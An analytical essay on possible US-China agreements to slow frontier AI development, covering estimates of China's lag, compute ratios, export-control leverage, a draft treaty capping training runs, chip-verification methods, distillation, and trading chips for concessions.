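In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci blamed Amodei's language. He thought it unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate, and suggested talking instead about what both countries stood to lose, as in the SALT talks. Amodei could use milder language without giving anything up. But Washington and Moscow signed the SALT agreements after decades of much harsher words, so the chip controls are probably the bigger obstacle.

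### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, has challenged the usual fear that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will carry on at the same speed and overtake them. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese laboratories save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that American laboratories have proven, and buying training materials that have become much cheaper within months, and some also steal secrets.

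The first figure comes from Epoch, a research group that dates models by their public release and finds that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk argues that this is about two months too low, because American companies often hold back their best models for months before releasing them. That would make the gap about nine months, so the headline figure of six to seven is probably low.

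The second figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between compute and capability, IFP calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the limited evidence on distillation, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, to estimate that this copying recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

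The result depends heavily on the compute ratio, which other researchers have calculated differently. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio at 9 to 1 nationally and about 3.5 to 1 between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart. The table below assumes that the real gap is seven months. It also assumes, as a rough approximation, that each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months to the lead.

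| Compute compared | Ratio | Lead that compute alone would give | Months left for copying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top American and Chinese laboratories | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6 |
| The two countries | 9 to 1 | 10 months | 3 |
| One leading laboratory in each | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months | None |

There is a case for using the bottom row, because a single laboratory trains each model. On that comparison, China's position is about what its compute would predict, which implies that copying has made no difference. That is hard to believe, since American companies have described very large distillation campaigns. But the figures do not establish that copying has advanced China by six months either.

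Who gains from a slowdown depends heavily on how much Chinese companies copy American ones. If a slowdown set American companies back six months and Chinese progress did not depend on theirs at all, the American lead would shrink from seven months to one. If Chinese companies could advance only by following, they would also lose six months and the lead would stay at seven. If they depended on American work for half their progress, the lead would be about four months.

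ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. Limiting the compute that American laboratories use would shrink their lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute. By the rule used in the table, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would lose about three months. If laboratories instead waited longer to release their models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy in the meantime, and the real gap might stay the same or widen. However, delaying releases would not stop a company from using its unreleased models to build better ones, which is Amodei's main concern.

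ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. The newsletter essay *America First* notes that some people who say a slowdown needs Chinese agreement also argue that China's progress depends on America's. If it does, Washington has less reason to offer Beijing anything, and a US slowdown would also slow China without giving it a say or any compensation.

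Parrack also thinks that the United States could slow down without losing its advantage over China, but his reason is that its compute matters more than its lead of a few months. He would limit the compute that companies use for research but let them keep running AI for customers. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left for its businesses and armed forces. The United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Equal limits on research would therefore leave the United States with a huge advantage in the use of AI, and a Chinese negotiator would presumably ask for limits on use too.

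Parrack calculates that a laboratory with 3.5 times a rival's compute might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra machines and AI researchers partly duplicate one another's work. It could slow to its rival's speed and use the rest of its compute for safety and security. He adds that a lead does little good if a foreign government can steal the models, and that American laboratories need time to protect them. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not cause much delay.

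Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. By his ratio, four equal Chinese laboratories working together would have slightly more compute than one leading American laboratory. American companies would find it harder to do the same because, according to Amodei, some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The other objections he raises are that export controls might fail and that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Parrack's case depends on keeping China short of chips, so it is also an argument against offering chips in exchange for a slowdown.

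### Threatening China with something worse

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China is unlikely to accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a mutual deal. Its strongest way to do that throttling is to restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and rented compute.

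A threat from Washington could make refusing a deal less attractive to Beijing. Suppose Chinese leaders think they have a 40 per cent chance of catching up if the race goes on. A deal that kept China in second place would take that chance away. If Washington could credibly threaten to cut the chance to 10 per cent unless China signed, China would lose much less by signing, and the deal's reduction in the risk of an AI disaster might be enough to persuade it.

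The threat works only if Washington carries it out when China refuses and holds it back when China complies. This conflicts with Amodei's plan to maintain export controls throughout. If China expects the tightest possible controls whatever it does, it has no reason to slow down to avoid them. The restrictions on rented chips that Washington announced in November 2026 had this weakness, because Washington did not ask Beijing for anything in exchange for dropping them.

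Under a deal of this kind, both countries would slow down at the same time, and the United States would also suspend its harshest controls for as long as China complied. China could cheat by training a model in secret, and the United States could do so by bringing back the controls on some other pretext after China had slowed down. China could not then recover the lost months.

China could also retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, said that Washington had to be careful because of China's controls on rare earths, and that American data centres relied on many Chinese components. A country that signs under threat may keep its promises late or only in part, as Japan did after 1986 and China after 2020. A laboratory's partial compliance with a limit on AI training is much harder to detect than a shortfall in soya bean purchases, which appears in customs figures.

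### A treaty against large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable AI, potentially for decades, rather than only slow it. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than humans and that building one could lead to human extinction.

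The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have banned training either of these 2025 models. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council.

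Both countries would have the same limit, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies would also give up far more planned investment. But the treaty would let countries keep using their current AI, so whoever had the best models when it took effect would keep them, and the other side could not train its own to match. The United States would also have more chips to run them on. China would therefore get parity in new training but might remain behind in everything that AI already does. It could narrow the gap by distilling American models in smaller runs, unless the treaty's limits on research prevented this.

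Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This assumes that China would maintain its pace, which ChinaTalk disputes. Scher and colleagues say that a pact between only the two countries would also fail, probably within a couple of years, when the next country caught up.

The treaty would take effect in stages, and both sides would have to find their chips and bring them under monitoring before either could rely on the ban. The United States has more chips to reveal, but disclosure could be more dangerous for China, because a country with few data centres loses a larger share of its capacity if an enemy destroys one.

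### Counting chips and checking what they do

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because they are expensive, a frontier model needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Older chips would be harder to find, and Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, power consumption data, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. China would have to reveal which chips its companies had smuggled and how they got them. It would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors so that the United States would know how many new chips they made.

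The draft would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips, an older Nvidia model, or their equivalent outside monitored sites. An H100 running at half its rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would take about a week to perform enough operations to trigger monitoring, but two years to reach the ban, so the rule on small groups seems reasonable.

Larger hidden stocks are a much more serious problem. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $31 million, a small sum for either government. A country with a million chips could hide 1,000 of them and its declaration would still be 99.9 per cent accurate, so any count of old chips would probably miss the error. The same site would need more than three years to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ban set at that level would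 be much easier to verify, but it would also allow far more capable models.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing, which satellites cannot show. The draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They might measure how much data moves between machines, because a large training run usually needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. This method has become less reliable because developers now improve models partly by having them produce and grade huge numbers of answers, which looks much like ordinary use.

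A developer could also keep a record of each training run, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals. An inspector would pick one interval at random, rerun it and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. Such checks can be effective even with a small sample. If a site has 10,000 chips and uses 500 of them for forbidden work, an inspector who checks 100 chips at random has less than a 1% chance of missing all 500. However, an inspector cannot sample chips they do not know about.

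Rerunning part of a training run to check it would require the model and some of its training data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Even an inspector who sees only the flow of data might learn how large the model is and how its developer divides the work. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could X-ray a missile container without opening the missile, but a model has no physical exterior to inspect instead. The closest equivalent would be a sealed computer that reruns the training and reports only whether the records match, though both governments would have to trust whoever built it.

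Scher and colleagues propose eventually replacing many inspections with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves. If Nvidia built the mechanism, Chinese officials could reasonably fear that it also sent information to Washington or could switch the chip off. American coded locks on Chinese nuclear weapons would have raised the same difficulty. If each country equipped its own chips, each would have to examine the other's designs.

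### Software and distillation

A limit on compute gets weaker over time because better methods let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations. A model trained just below the limit in 2030 might be far more capable than one trained just below it today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better methods, using laws in each country and several kinds of monitoring.

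Research is much harder to monitor than chips. A new method may begin as an idea tested on a few machines, and a researcher can memorize it and take it elsewhere. To check compliance properly, a foreign inspector would have to read researchers' messages and judge whether a project was dangerous or ordinary. Whistleblowers could help, but reporting a secret project is riskier for a researcher in Beijing than for one in California. So American violations would probably be exposed more often, and Washington might conclude that only its own companies were obeying the ban.

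Distillation mainly benefits the side that is behind, so a ban on distilling the other country's models would in practice restrict China, even if it applied to both countries. China's Commerce Ministry has dismissed American accusations of harmful distillation as groundless and says that many AI companies use the technique. China has little reason to accept a ban without getting something in return.

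American companies have tried to stop distillation themselves, mainly by hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. ChinaTalk reports an early estimate by Anthropic that its measures cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies were assessing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them.

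Chinese resellers already offer access to Anthropic's Claude through other countries, and some sell the answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect a model's programming ability, since customers have to see the finished code and the steps the model took on their own computers. A Chinese company can test whether the code works and train on the code that does. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign that targeted software engineering and long tasks.

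A government inspector would find it hard to prove that a Chinese company had trained its model on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation. The American company can see the questions but not how the answers are used, and the Chinese company can say that an ordinary customer asked the questions. Stopping distillation completely would mean closing American models to most foreign users, which would cost American companies a lot of business.

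### Could Washington pay with chips?

The most valuable concession Washington could offer China for a slowdown is probably lifting some of its export controls. Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* reports that China's clearest request before the September summit was for looser controls, and that China had separately asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly. The American requests concerned cyberattacks, sharing information about threats, and distillation.

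The Trump administration has already relaxed some of the controls in exchange for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China if they paid 15 per cent of the revenue to the Treasury. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that Trump had first asked for 20 per cent. That December he approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200, and in January 2026 the government put a 25 per cent tariff on those sent to China. These decisions make it hard to argue that Washington could never relax controls in exchange for a safety commitment.

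Offering the H200 would give Washington little leverage, though. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but no chips had arrived, and Beijing told companies to pause their orders and use Chinese chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) had argued that the United States got little in return for giving China chips that Beijing did not even want. To win a real concession, Washington would probably have to offer memory, chipmaking equipment or better chips, the items it most wants to withhold.

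Chinese negotiators could argue that they cannot be expected to accept a limit while the United States also restricts their supply of chips, since they would give up the race and get nothing in return. Americans might also have reasons to ease the restrictions. China would then have less reason to build a supply chain that the United States cannot see or influence, and chips bought openly under an agreement would be much easier to count than smuggled ones.

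The main argument against lifting controls is that extra chips for China would reduce the US lead that makes a slowdown possible. By the rough rule used earlier, halving the US compute advantage from 16:1 to 8:1 would shorten that lead by about three months. Anthropic says the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its compute advantage. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Its reasoning also applies better to forcing China to negotiate than to getting China's consent. A China that was far behind might agree to a limit to slow the leader, as Japan did in 1922, or refuse because it wanted to catch up first, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

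A smaller exchange might involve models instead of chips. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that both governments have begun to restrict their own most capable models and each other's. He thinks both should be eager to use the dialogue on AI to step back. American companies would keep the cheap Chinese models that many of them use, and Chinese researchers would no longer need intermediaries to reach American models. But official access would also give Chinese laboratories more to distil, so Washington would probably ask for enforceable limits on distillation first.

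Chips also raise the problem of who acts first, because Washington could not take them back if China broke its promise. Washington could reduce this risk by letting Chinese companies rent compute abroad, month by month, for as long as China kept to the agreement. The data centre's owner could see at least roughly how they used it, which would also help with verification. But Chinese companies would dislike running their most valuable work on machines that a foreign owner could watch or switch off, and Beijing would probably still want some chips of its own.
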